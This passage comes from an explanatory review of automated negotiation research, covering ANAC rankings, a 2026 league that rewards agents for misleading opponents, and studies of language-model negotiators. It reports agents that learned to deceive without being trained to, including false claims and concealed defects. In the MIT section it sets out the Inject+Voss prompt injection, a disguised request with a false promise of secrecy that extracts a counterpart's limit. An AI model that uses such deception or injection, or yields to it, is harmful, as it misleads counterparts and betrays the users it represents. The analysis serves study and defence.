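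MiCRO's worst result was against ProcrastinAgent. Neither agent exploited the other, but both did badly for their users, with MiCRO averaging 0.104 and ProcrastinAgent 0.085. MiCRO's agreements were worth about 0.90 to it on average, and if that also held here, the two agents reached a deal in about one session in nine. ProcrastinAgent's name suggests that it concedes late. MiCRO stays near the top of its list of deals while its opponent makes few new offers, so it may have no time left to work down the list once the opponent starts conceding.

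SuperAgent averaged 0.547 against ProcrastinAgent, so the deals were there to be made.

Renting attributes MiCRO's low ranking to a failure to exploit weaker opponents or to reach agreement with them. The payoff table suggests that failing to reach agreement hurt MiCRO more. Its four lowest scores came against ProcrastinAgent, SmartAgent, BIUagent and Tjaronchery10Agent, the four agents with the lowest agreement rates in the tournament. These pairings account for about 60% of ChargingBoul's lead over MiCRO.

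At the other extreme, AgentFish reached agreement in 99.7% of its sessions and finished 16th. It averaged 0.590, while its opponents averaged 0.911.

### Agreement falls as interests conflict

In the rerun, 18.4% of the sessions ended without a deal. Both sides got zero in those sessions, so almost any agreement would have been better for both. Failures were much more common when the two sides' interests conflicted more, as measured by the opposition score.

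| Opposition score | Agreement rate | Average utility per agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 93% | 0.877 |
| 0.20 to 0.325 | 83% | 0.784 |
| Above 0.325 | 68% | 0.690 |

Even the last group includes scenarios in which both sides can do fairly well. With an opposition score of 0.325, each side can get a utility of 0.77 if a deal on the Pareto frontier gives them equal utility.

About half of the drop in average utility between the first group and the last came from worse deals, and the rest came from sessions that ended without a deal. A study of only completed agreements would therefore miss about half of the drop.

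The ranking also changed with the level of conflict in the scenarios. DreamTeam109Agent came seventh in the scenarios with the least conflict and first in those with the most, where its willingness to accept poor deals helped it more. The kind of scenario the organisers generate can therefore affect who wins.

### How much the ranking depends on who entered

The 2011 final had already suggested that rankings depend on who takes part. With 19 agents, Renting and colleagues could examine this much more thoroughly. They used the results of a full tournament to calculate the ranking within every possible group of two or more agents, 524,268 groups in all. Reusing the results this way is reasonable because, as far as they know, each agent considered only its current opponent and its history with that opponent.

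Every agent came first in some groups, and Renting concludes that winning was at least partly a matter of chance. But some agents won far more often than others. ChargingBoul won 68% of the groups it was in and never finished below sixth. LuckyAgent2022 won 48% of its groups, SuperAgent 34% and DreamTeam109Agent 22%, while MiCRO won less than 1%. Each agent was in about 262,000 groups, of which GEAAgent won only 50. Leaving out some entrants could easily have changed the order at the top, but it would rarely have made a weak agent the winner.

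These groups contain only agents from 2022, and a new set of opponents can change the rankings more. *ChargingBoul* reports that its agent came tenth, with an average of 0.62, when the designers of ANOTO, a later agent, tested it against strong agents from several sources. MiCRO rose from tenth in 2022 to second in 2023.

### Average score or equilibrium?

The two methods give very different answers about MiCRO. Renting objects both to their assumptions about which agents people will meet or choose and to their use of averages. An average ranks agents in a single order even when the better agent depends on the opponent. Renting also thinks averages have held back the field. Researchers usually take a set of strong agents, design a new one that beats their average, and add it to the set for the next researcher to beat. In Renting's view, the new agent is only specialised for that set, and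 adding it changes the benchmark without necessarily improving it.

Equilibrium analysis gives no weight to agents that nobody would choose. But there may be several equilibria, with no way to tell which one people will end up in, and an equilibrium can be unfair to one side. The analysis also picks out only MiCRO and SuperAgent and doesn't rank the other 17 agents.

Renting and colleagues looked for something better and rejected each candidate:

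- Elo ratings, the system used in chess, assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Adding copies of an agent also changes the ratings.
- Nash averaging weights opponents by an equilibrium, but it works only when one side's gain is the other's loss.
- α-rank, which ranks agents by simulating how they would spread through a population, gave different orders depending on a setting the researchers had to choose.
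- Voting methods use only the order of the results and ignore how large the differences are.
- A method based on correlated equilibria came closest, but it needs an outside party to coordinate the two sides' choices, which may be unrealistic in a negotiation.

Renting now thinks it unlikely that a single best measure exists, and recommends testing agents on specific applications, such as scheduling meetings, where the task helps determine what counts as success. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues similarly argue that whether modeling opponents is worthwhile depends on what makes the environment difficult.

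The better measure for choosing an agent depends on the counterparts it will meet. If they are a mixed crowd that has not studied the agent, an average is more informative, provided it weights them by how often they are likely to appear. MiCRO would be a poor choice in a crowd with many agents like ProcrastinAgent, whatever its equilibrium result. If counterparts can find out which agent they face and choose accordingly, the average can be badly misleading, as with DreamTeam109Agent, which scored only 0.445 against SmartAgent.

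The equilibrium result is more relevant in that case, but it still understates the danger, because SmartAgent did that much damage to the official winner without being designed to. The league released the entrants' code only after the competition, so teams could not study a rival's agent and write one to beat it.

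## The 2026 league, where agents were scored on misleading each other

Every agent in the 2022 league revealed some of its preferences through its offers. Hiding them helped only if it led to a better deal, because the league scored only deals. The 2026 league rewarded deception directly. In addition to the score for their deal, two agents split one extra point according to how well each had misled the other about its preferences. The organisers had announced the plan in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), saying they wanted to explore deception and its counter-measures.

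The organisers also simplified the setting. Each negotiation had a set number of rounds, known to both agents, so a faster program could not make more offers. Agents met the same opponents several times but could not save anything between negotiations, so they could not recognise an opponent that had fooled them before.

### Pretending to want the bananas

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) introduces the task with an example in which Anna and Bart divide a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart the reverse. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the cherries are worth 5 points to Anna, the apples 4 and the bananas 1. For Bart, the bananas are worth 5, the apples 4 and the cherries 1.

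If both are honest, Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas, and they halve the apples. But Anna knows Bart wants the bananas, and she could pretend to want them most too. The last column of the table shows what Bart thinks Anna is getting if he believes her tastes match his.

| Division | Anna's points | Bart's points | Anna's points, as Bart sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: cherries and half the apples. Bart: bananas and half the apples | 7 | 7 | 3 |
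| Anna: cherries and all the apples. Bart: bananas | 9 | 5 | 5 |

If Bart is deceived, he thinks the honest division is unfair to Anna. She can then offer him the bananas in exchange for everything else, and he accepts because he believes they would each get 5 points.

The trick works because it hides from Bart how much he and Anna can gain by trading. If their tastes were identical, they would have only 10 points to divide. They can reach 14 because each cares little about the other's favourite fruit. Bart doesn't know about the extra 4 points, so Anna takes them all.

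Anna also risks being offered the bananas, because Bart would be equally happy with the apples and cherries, which are worth 5 to him. The bananas are worth 1 to her, so she would have to refuse what she had been asking for.

### Dividing the extra point

Agents in the league exchange offers without any text, so they can misrepresent their preferences only through what they propose and refuse. To measure the effect, ANAC has each agent estimate its opponent's utility function. Agent A's score for a deal $o$ is

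$$\text{score}_A = \frac{u_A(o) - r_A}{\max(u_A) - r_A} + \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_A + \tau_B}, \qquad \tau_A = \frac{1 + d(\hat{u}_B, u_B)}{2}$$

The first term is A's gain over its reservation value $r_A$, as a share of the most it could have gained. The second is A's share of the extra point. $\tau_A$ measures how accurately A has estimated B's utility function. In its formula, $\hat{u}_B$ is A's estimate and $u_B$ is the real function. The function $d$ is the Kendall rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which the two rank the possible deals. It is the number of pairs of deals that the estimate puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties.

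The machine example has six deals and therefore 15 pairs. Suppose the buyer orders 12 of the seller's pairs correctly and the seller orders 6 of the buyer's correctly. The correlations are 0.6 and −0.2, which give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4. Without ties, an agent's accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly. The buyer then receives 0.8/1.2, or 0.67 of the point, and the seller receives 0.33.

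If they agree on the high price with fast delivery, the seller gets the better deal, with a normalised gain of 0.63 to the buyer's 0.43. But the buyer has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.96.

An agent can raise its share by reading its opponent's preferences better or by hiding its own better. Hiding helps more when the agent is ahead, and reading helps more when it is behind. The buyer, which is ahead, would raise its share from 0.67 to 0.71 if it got the remaining three pairs right, but to 0.80 if it misled the seller about three more. The seller would raise its share from 0.33 to 0.43 if it got three more pairs right, but only to 0.40 if it misled the buyer about three more.

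An agent can gain only so much by hiding information, because an opponent that learns nothing can still guess at random, which gives a correlation of about 0 and an accuracy of 0.5. Against that opponent, even an agent whose own estimate is perfect gets only two thirds of the point. To get more, it has to mislead the opponent into an estimate that is worse than a random guess.

Under ANAC's rules, the agents divide the point even when they fail to make a deal. An agent that produces no estimate gets none of the point, and its opponent gets all of it unless the opponent has no useful estimate either.

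### What misleading offers cost

Entrants could expect to face agents that used frequency models, which estimate a negotiator's preferences by counting what it asks for. ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* (2026) supplied three sample agents to build on, and two of them used such a model.

Suppose the buyer of the machine uses HardHeaded's frequency model, which was wrong about the seller earlier. The table compares five sequences of offers the seller could make. It assumes the seller has modelled the buyer perfectly, so differences in the seller's share come only from how well it misleads the buyer. The last column gives the seller's normalised gain if the buyer takes the worst deal the seller has offered.

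| Seller's offers | Buyer's accuracy | Seller's share of the extra point | Seller's gain from its worst offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five offers, conceding step by step | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| The same five in the misleading order | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Only its favourite deal | 0.85 | 0.54 | buyer refuses |
| Its favourite once, then high price and fast delivery ten times | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
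| Five offers step by step, then the last one ten more times | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Changing the order of the offers reversed the model's weights on price and delivery but barely affects the score here. The buyer still gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. A model can have the wrong weights and still correctly show that the seller prefers a high price to a low one and slow delivery to fast.

A seller that only repeats its favourite deal hides its preferences surprisingly poorly. The repeated offer shows the buyer the seller's best value for every issue, which is enough for an accuracy of 0.85.

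Repeatedly offering the middle price with fast delivery misleads the buyer most, but it is a poor trade-off for the seller. The seller gains 0.18 of the extra point compared with conceding openly. However, its standing offer is worth only 0.35 to it, and the buyer now believes that this is the seller's favourite deal. A buyer that trusts its model of the seller will aim for that deal to accommodate the seller. The high price with fast delivery would have been worth 0.44 more to the seller in normalised gain, more than twice what it gained from the deception.

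The seller is much safer repeating an offer that it would be happy for the buyer to accept. Ten proposals of the high price with fast delivery make the model predict that the seller prefers fast delivery. If the buyer then accepts, the seller gets its fair reference deal and 0.60 of the point, for a total of 1.22. Anna's lie similarly leads to a deal she wants.

An agent gives up a lot of utility by making misleading offers in this example, partly because there are only six deals. In a domain with thousands, many deals are worth about the same to an agent, so it can choose the most misleading of them and lose almost no utility. If the machine also came in several colours, and colour made up 2% of the seller's utility, a seller that insisted on blue in every offer while varying the price would lead the model to put more and more weight on colour. The seller would lose at most 0.02 in utility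 by doing this.

### Estimates that are harder to mislead

The buyer could defend itself against repetition by counting each distinct offer only once. Its accuracy after the ten repeated concessions would then rise from 0.47 to 0.87. But its accuracy against an honest seller would fall from 1.00 to 0.87, because the deal a seller repeats early on is its favourite, and the buyer would lose that evidence. A deceptive seller could also get around the defence by changing the colour in each offer.

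The simplest of ANAC's sample agents assumes that the opponent's preferences are the exact reverse of its own, a cruder estimate that no offer can influence. For the buyer of the machine, this gets 12 of the 15 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.8. The frequency model is more accurate than this against a seller that concedes openly, and less accurate against both sellers that repeat a concession.

That estimate would earn a respectable share of the extra point but be nearly useless for bargaining. According to it, the seller prefers a low price with slow delivery to a high price with fast delivery, although the first is worth 0.30 to the seller and the second 0.70. A buyer agent that believes this has no reason to look for a trade of price against speed, so it makes Bart's mistake even though no one has deceived it.

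The extra point therefore doesn't directly measure what deception is worth to a user. Outside the competition, nobody rewards an agent for leaving its counterpart confused, and confusion can keep both sides from reaching the deal they would have preferred.

### Scores during the season

ANAC ran test tournaments throughout the season, and entrants could revise their agents after each one. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) includes the leaderboard from the end of the season, based on 25,600 negotiations over eight scenarios. ChangAgent led with a score of 5,154, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. ANAC does not explain the scale. Most scores were close, with 33 of the 38 agents between 4,001 and 5,154.

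These are not the final standings, which ANAC announced in Bremen on 20 August 2026. ANAC (2026) cleared 32 agents for the official competition. It excluded Snake and the agents in eighth and tenth place for breaking the naming rules, and two lower-placed agents because their teams had submitted neither a report nor a description. The order of the remaining agents may also have changed, since rankings in earlier years changed with the list of entrants.

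The leaderboard also combines each agent's two scores into one number, so it cannot show whether ChangAgent led because it misled its opponents, read them well, or made better deals. Ranking deceptive methods would require the two scores separately, along with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

An earlier test run gives a little more detail. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) covers 700 negotiations among five agents on 7 May.

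| Agent | Lowest score | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0 | 0 | 6,401 | 10,000 | 5,075 |
| Default agent | 446 | 2,600 | 4,559 | 7,097 | 4,862 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 4,983 | 9,802 | 4,839 |

The Boulware agent came first even though it scored 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations, meaning it gained nothing from a deal and received no share of the extra point. It probably failed to reach agreement in those negotiations, since a simple clock-based agent that makes no estimate of its opponent would score 0 whenever that happened. The default agent never scored 0. So an ordinary tough bargainer could lead a small field in a league about deception, at least in May.

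By the end of the season, the default agent ranked last with a score of 1,245, a drop of three quarters. The scenarios may have changed as well as the opponents, but a drop that large suggests the entrants had become much harder to bargain with.

### From misleading offers to false statements

Negotiation programs misrepresented their preferences years before a league rewarded them for it. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a system that Lewis and colleagues at Meta trained in 2017 to play a negotiation game with people, in *Deal or No Deal*. The system learned to feign interest in items it did not want, so that it could later give them up and present this as a compromise. The researchers had rewarded the system only for its results, and they wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The survey also cites 2023 experiments by Schulz and colleagues,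 in which agents learned to deceive the other party through their actions in a negotiating game, again without being trained to deceive.

The Meta system wrote messages as well as making offers, and a negotiator that can write has more ways to mislead. The seller of the machine could do any of the following:

- bluff, by holding out for the high price as if it would never take less;
- conceal, by talking about the warranty when the buyer asks whether the motor has ever failed;
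- make a false statement, by saying that another firm has already offered the high price when none has.

Professional negotiators tend to treat lying, avoiding a question and opening with a high demand very differently. Some of them, and some ethicists, regard deception as normal in bargaining, and nearly everyone accepts a high opening demand. But a buyer who later finds a broken motor will not care much whether the seller denied the fault or avoided the question.

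Researchers also differ on what counts as dishonesty in language-model negotiators. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, includes bargaining games between seven language models. A buyer and a seller have up to eight rounds to agree on the price of an item. Only the seller knows whether its condition is good, flawed or bad, but both can see the market price for each condition. Each side also has private facts, such as its reservation price, how urgently it needs a deal and whether anyone else is interested.

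A separate language model then checks each message against the sender's private facts and the conversation so far. It marks a message as a falsehood only if the sender makes a flat claim about itself or the item that contradicts either of these. Examples include a buyer saying "our budget stops at the middle price" when it could pay more, inventing a rival buyer or a deadline, denying a listed defect, and denying something the sender said earlier. Hedged claims, opinions and claims about motives do not count. A buyer that could pay more may therefore say "I'd be reluctant to go higher", and a seller may make up a touching reason for selling, without being marked for a falsehood.

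The strict standard makes the judge's decisions easier to check because most of them follow from the private facts. But it also means the count omits misleading but careful wording, which a more capable negotiator may well prefer. The researchers exclude offers that are only a number, so a bluff like Anna's would appear in their data only if she put it in words.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) measures concealment. In its buyer-seller test, the seller has a private list of problems with the item, and the buyer asks one question meant to reveal a particular problem. The seller replies in ordinary language and, at the same time, chooses an action, either disclosing the problem or concealing it. Choosing to conceal counts as deceptive however the reply is worded. This scoring needs no judge, but it treats an evasive answer the same as an outright denial.

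| Behaviour | 2026 league | *Telling FIBS* | *The Point of No Return* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making offers that suggest false preferences | rewarded if the opponent's estimate gets worse | not counted | not measured |
| Evading a question about a known fault | not possible | not counted | deceptive |
| Denying a known fault | not possible | falsehood | deceptive |

A model could therefore behave the same way in both tests and have a low rate of falsehoods in one and a high rate of deception in the other. A reported rate of "lying" is hard to interpret without knowing what the test counted as a lie.

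*The Point of No Return* also includes a job negotiation, in which a candidate and a hiring manager discuss the role before the written offer appears and the candidate gives a final answer. Any deception comes at that last step, in polished professional language, so someone who checked only the earlier messages would find no signs of bad faith.

### Whether dishonesty pays

The league counts misleading an opponent as a success in itself. Researchers can ask whether dishonest language models get better deals than honest ones.

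In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers through a text channel. In some games both sides had complete information, in others one side knew more, and in others each was uncertain about the other. All the off-the-shelf models departed substantially from what game theory predicts for rational players. They tried to deceive each other about their private information but could not use an information advantage efficiently.

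The fruit example shows how both can be true. Anna gained 2 extra points by feigning interest in bananas, but only because she knew what Bart wanted and then made a proposal that used his mistake to reach a deal. A model that invents a rival buyer and then accepts the same price as before gains nothing from the lie.

Training changed this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to maximise its financial results, and it became a stronger and more dishonest negotiator. Together with the Meta result, this suggests that developers who reward a negotiator only for its deals should expect some deception even if they never ask for it. The two results are more convincing together because one system was a small network from 2017 and the other was a modern language model. A developer could penalise false statements during training, but the model might then learn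 to mislead with hedged statements that the penalty doesn't cover.

Scoring only the deals would not reveal the change. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on scenarios from a business school's negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students. It also examined lying and reputation alongside the share of the available value each model won, all of which a user would want to know about if they had to deal with the same supplier again next year.

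### When to believe a claim

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also studied credulity, a model's tendency to trust what the other side tells it. Both credulity and disbelief have drawbacks.

Suppose the seller of the machine has offered the high price with fast delivery and says that it can go no lower. The deal is worth 0.60 to the buyer. If the claim is false and the buyer holds out, it will get the middle price with fast delivery, worth 0.80. If the claim is true, the talks will fail and the buyer will get its reservation value of 0.30. With a probability $p$ that the seller is lying, holding out is the better choice when

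$$0.80\,p + 0.30\,(1-p) > 0.60$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.6. A buyer that thinks half of all such claims are lies should still accept. A test that scored it on how often it gave in to false claims would count this as a failure, although accepting was the right decision given what it knew.

The answer depends heavily on the buyer's alternatives. If the alternative supplier were worth 0.55, as in the earlier variation, the buyer should hold out whenever the chance of a lie is above 0.2. A negotiator with a poor fallback may have to act on a claim it only half believes.

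## The MIT competition between prompted language models

ANAC's main league is for programs. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a tournament in which entrants instead wrote prompts, or instructions in ordinary language. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition and its results. Every agent ran on the same language model, so any lasting differences between agents came from their prompts.

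The competition had 278 participants from more than 40 countries. Of these, 254 took part in a preliminary round and 197 in the final. About 31% had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and 19% had no background in computer science.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, because it was cheap and followed instructions closely in pilot tests. They told it to act as if it knew nothing about bargaining and to take its whole approach from the entrant's prompt. They also gave it a role, the details of the scenario and the option of walking away.

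Entrants practised by running their own prompts against each other in the sale of a used lamp. The preliminary round then tested the prompts on the sale of a used table, which entrants had not seen before. After getting their results, entrants had five days to revise their prompts and could also practise on a rental contract. The final prompt had to work for any role.

In each scenario, every pair of agents negotiated twice, swapping roles the second time.

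| Scenario | Round | Negotiations | Agreement rate | Lowest and highest rate for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a table | Preliminary | 64,262 | 75% | 9% and 96% |
| Price of a chair | Final | 38,612 | 68% | 40% and 86% |
| Employment contract | Final | 38,612 | 69% | 44% and 84% |
| Rental contract | Final | 38,612 | 63% | 39% and 87% |

The organisers scored agents on value claimed, value created, the counterpart's satisfaction and the number of messages they needed. In the price negotiations, value claimed was the agent's gain over its reservation value. In the contract negotiations, it was the agent's own points, with a maximum of 3,500 and 500 for each side if they failed to agree. Value created was the two sides' total points. To measure satisfaction, the organisers had the counterpart's model fill in a questionnaire that psychologists use with human negotiators. In a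 separate check, a model's ratings of 228 transcripts correlated at 0.58 with the ratings given by the people who had negotiated.

### Most of the scores depended on reaching a deal

In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair to the shop for $40. Any price in between would have been better for both than no deal, yet 32% of the negotiations failed.

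These failures also largely determined the scores for value created. A rental deal was worth nearly 5,500 points to the two sides together, and a failure was worth 1,000. If every deal had been worth exactly 5,500, the agents with the lowest and highest agreement rates would have averaged about 2,750 and 4,900 points. The actual lowest and highest averages were 2,708 and 4,891. Differences in agreement rates therefore explain nearly all of this range, although Vaccaro and colleagues interpret it as evidence of how much skill at finding joint gains matters.

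Counterparts also reported more satisfaction when they reached a deal. In the rental negotiation, their ratings averaged about 5.6 with a deal and a little over 2 without one. An agent that closed more deals therefore scored higher on both value created and satisfaction almost automatically.

Some agents agreed to deals that left their users worse off than walking away. In one chair negotiation that the researchers print in full, the buyer paid $126 after the seller added a small cushion, although the shop would have charged $120. Unless the researchers recorded some prices wrongly, the preliminary round must have included more such deals. The standard deviation of an agent's gain from a deal about the table was about $63. It could not have been more than $50 if every price had fallen between the two sides' reservation values, because their gains added up to about $100.

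### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts independently, and the two sets of ratings agreed well. The researchers then estimated how an agent's result $Y$ in a negotiation varied with its two scores:

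$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{warmth} + \beta_2 \times \text{dominance} + \varepsilon$$

The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the differences in outcome associated with one extra point of warmth or dominance, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. The table shows these differences in the agent's own gain or points, multiplied by 50, which is roughly the number of points between a neutral prompt and a very warm or very dominant one.

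| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | not significant | not significant |
| Chair | +$3 | not significant | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | not significant | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | not significant | not significant |

Warm agents usually got worse terms but made more deals. Agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth had an agreement rate about 20 percentage points higher in the table negotiation and about 10 percentage points higher in each of the others. In the rental negotiation, each side earned about 2,700 points on average with a deal and 500 without one, so a few more deals easily made up for earning 90 fewer points per deal.

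If the agents had behaved as before but had a better fallback in the rental negotiation, worth about 2,200 points, warmth would have brought no overall advantage. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may also matter less against a counterpart with very poor alternatives, because such a counterpart may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

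Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned in single negotiations. They matter more for an agent's average over hundreds of negotiations. The 226 points in the rental scenario are slightly more than the standard deviation of agents' averages (208).

More dominant agents tended to get better terms in the chair and employment negotiations. In the main analysis, dominance wasn't significantly linked to the agreement rate in any scenario, so the results don't support the idea that firmness alone drives counterparts away. When the researchers added the counterpart's scores to the analysis, a more dominant counterpart was associated with fewer deals in the table negotiation, but not in the final round. Agents that were both cold and firm could still do badly. An agent called The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth,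 turned down $125 for the chair and held out for $140. The buyer left, and the agent had only the shop's $40 to fall back on.

Therapist 2.0, the agent that sold the chair for $126, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was prompted to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get a better deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving counterparts satisfied.

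The 2025 paper's summary says that warm agents claimed less in the deals they reached. MIT Sloan's account of the version that *PNAS* published in 2026 instead emphasises that warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold ones. That is a reasonable description of average earnings, but a reader could easily conclude that friendliness gets better terms, and the 2025 results suggest the opposite.

### What the correlations can show

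Every agent faced every other agent, so no agent did well just by drawing easy opponents. But the researchers did not assign warmth to prompts, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, their writers may have known more about negotiation or reminded the model to discuss every issue. The large number of negotiations doesn't solve this problem, because the final had only 197 prompts. The dominance score also counted advice about opening offers and using alternatives, so a high score could reflect ordinary bargaining skill as well as a forceful manner.

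Comparing only completed deals can also exaggerate the disadvantage of warmth. If a warm agent settles a difficult negotiation on poor terms where a cold agent would have reached no deal, its user is better off, but the agent's average value per deal falls.

Entrants seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from the preliminary round. The 157 who submitted prompts to both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, even though warm agents had earned more.

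An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning a style to each agent. Vaccaro presented preliminary results from one, in which chatbots with different instructions negotiated against people, at a summit of the Program on Negotiation (2025), a consortium of MIT, Harvard and Tufts. Chatbots told to be warm left people more satisfied but got worse results, while those told to be dominant got better results but left people less satisfied. Chatbots told to be both did better than uninstructed chatbots on both measures.

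This supports combining the two styles, as Therapist 2.0 did, rather than relying on warmth alone. Warmth helped overall in the competition because it prevented failed negotiations, and people may be slower than GPT-4o-mini to walk away from a cold negotiator.

### Preparing before each negotiation

The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, made the model prepare before making an offer. The model had to rank its goals, work out what each issue was worth, set a range of acceptable prices and a point at which to walk away, and consider what the counterpart probably wanted. It then compared possible strategies and wrote a plan with an opening position, concessions, a target and a limit. The prompt also told it to hide all of this from the counterpart.

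These steps cover much of what a programmed negotiator represents in code and numbers, including a utility function, a concession schedule and an opponent model. NegoMate wrote them out in words for each new scenario. It ranked first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created.

In one chair negotiation, NegoMate was the seller and planned to accept no less than $100, although its fallback was only $40. The buyer opened at $80 and eventually paid $100, which gave NegoMate $60 of the $80 available. The high minimum worked well here, but NegoMate would have lost a profitable sale if the buyer had refused to pay more than $90.

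NegoMate's success is only suggestive evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps. Its prompt also contained other advice, such as letting the counterpart name a price first, and the researchers did not test it with parts removed. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so the same prompt would probably give less of an advantage today.

### Getting a counterpart to reveal its limit

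Preparation helps less if the counterpart can get the model to reveal its plans. Taivo Pungas, of the negotiation-software company Pactum, entered an agent called Inject+Voss that tried this through prompt injection. It first asked for an offer on every issue, then sent a message that looked like a technical request. The message asked the counterpart to list its planned offers down to its final one and falsely promised that the other side would not see the answer.

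If the counterpart complied, Inject+Voss accepted the final offer on the list. Otherwise, it answered each proposal by asking how it was supposed to agree to that, a tactic from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, and accepted an offer only after the counterpart had made it five times in a row.

In a sample negotiation over the chair, the buyer offered $100. After the injection, the buyer listed offers of $100, $110 and $120, and the seller, Inject+Voss, sold it the chair for $120. The seller got the whole $80 gain, and the buyer did no better than it would have at the shop. A price of $80 would have split the gain equally.

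This buyer had already mentioned the shop's price in its first message, as had the buyers in all the other chair negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues print, usually to argue for a lower price. There are only six examples, chosen as illustrations, but they suggest that models may disclose important information without any attack. The injection still helped the seller, because it turned a figure the buyer was using as an argument into an offer the seller could accept.

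According to Pungas, in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, agents that had disclosed their preferences seemed to feel bound by them. He also looked for weaknesses in other participants' agents in several other ways:

- Claiming that the counterpart had already offered a better price did not work, and neither did trying to trigger the model's safety training.
- Saying that he had lost the counterpart's offers and asking for a reminder often produced a figure close to its limit.
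- Proposing steadily worse terms, while adding absurd extras such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, kept the conversation going until the agent revealed its minimum and accepted it.

Inject+Voss did very well at claiming value. Vaccaro and colleagues rank it second on that measure, while Pungas reports winning first place. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall result. Satisfaction depended mainly on reaching a deal, so Inject+Voss probably failed to reach one quite often, and its rule about five identical offers would have added to this. Its ranking reflects both the injection and the hard bargaining, so it is unclear how much the injection contributed by itself.

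Inject+Voss was also exploitable. A buyer that knew its rules could have listed $50 as its final offer for the chair, and Inject+Voss would probably have accepted.

### What a counterpart can send

A counterpart can influence a programmed negotiator only through the content and timing of its offers. In the MIT competition, a counterpart could write anything, which gave it more ways to attack.

| What the counterpart tries | Programmed negotiator | Language models in the MIT competition |
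|---|---|---|
| Holding out for better terms | Works against agents that concede on a schedule | Often worked when the counterpart kept the conversation going |
| Asking for the agent's limit | No way to ask | Often produced a figure close to the limit |
| Disguising a request as a technical instruction | No way to send one | Led some agents to list their final offers |
| Inventing an earlier offer | The agent can check its record | Failed when Pungas tried it |
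| Adding something outside the agreed issues | Not possible in a fixed domain | Could win a concession, as the cushion did |

The competition's software made the difference especially large. Pungas explains that it passed the counterpart's messages to the model as ordinary user messages with a role label. People normally use the same kind of message to give a chatbot instructions, so the model had to work out from the label and the text that these came from an adversary.

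He proposes a hybrid system in which a language model handles the conversation while ordinary code does the calculations and checks the limits. Pactum sells negotiation systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the $126 chair is a good argument for it. A limit in code would have stopped that buyer from paying more than $120, but it would not have stopped the other buyer from revealing that it would pay $120, or from paying exactly that. Preventing this would require controlling what the model says as well as what it accepts.

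The organisers chose a model that followed instructions closely, which may have made prompt injection easier. Newer models may resist it better, and the comparison with business students in *PieArena* suggests that they also bargain better in general. But an agent that bargains well can still reveal its limit to a counterpart that asks in the right way, so a test of its security has to include counterparts that try to extract that limit.

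## Language models against programmed negotiators

The MIT competition compared language models only with one another. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues put nine language models into a simulated freight market with programmed negotiators. The researchers all work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated negotiation software for the freight industry.

In the simulation, shippers with goods to move negotiate with carriers that have trucks. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, over price alone. Many of these negotiations end in agreement, but each shipper can use only one carrier and each carrier can serve only one shipper, so a matching step decides which deals stand. Each shipper first applies to the carrier that agreed to the lowest price. A carrier with several applications provisionally keeps the one that pays most and rejects the others. The rejected shippers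 then apply to their next-cheapest carriers, and this continues until no rejected shipper has a carrier left to apply to. A carrier can therefore negotiate a good price and still get no business because a rival was cheaper.

Agents without a match score zero. A matched carrier scores the price minus the route's average reference price. This margin can be negative, because the rules let carriers go as low as 7.5% below the reference price.

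### Nine engines in three markets

The researchers first tested nine programs, which they call engines. In the balanced market, all nine played as both shippers and carriers. In the other two, the researchers removed two engines from one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs. The table shows the engines' results as carriers in the balanced market and in the market with seven shippers and nine carriers.

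| Engine | How it chooses its offers | Match rate, balanced | Match rate, few shippers | Average margin, balanced ($) | Average margin, few shippers ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
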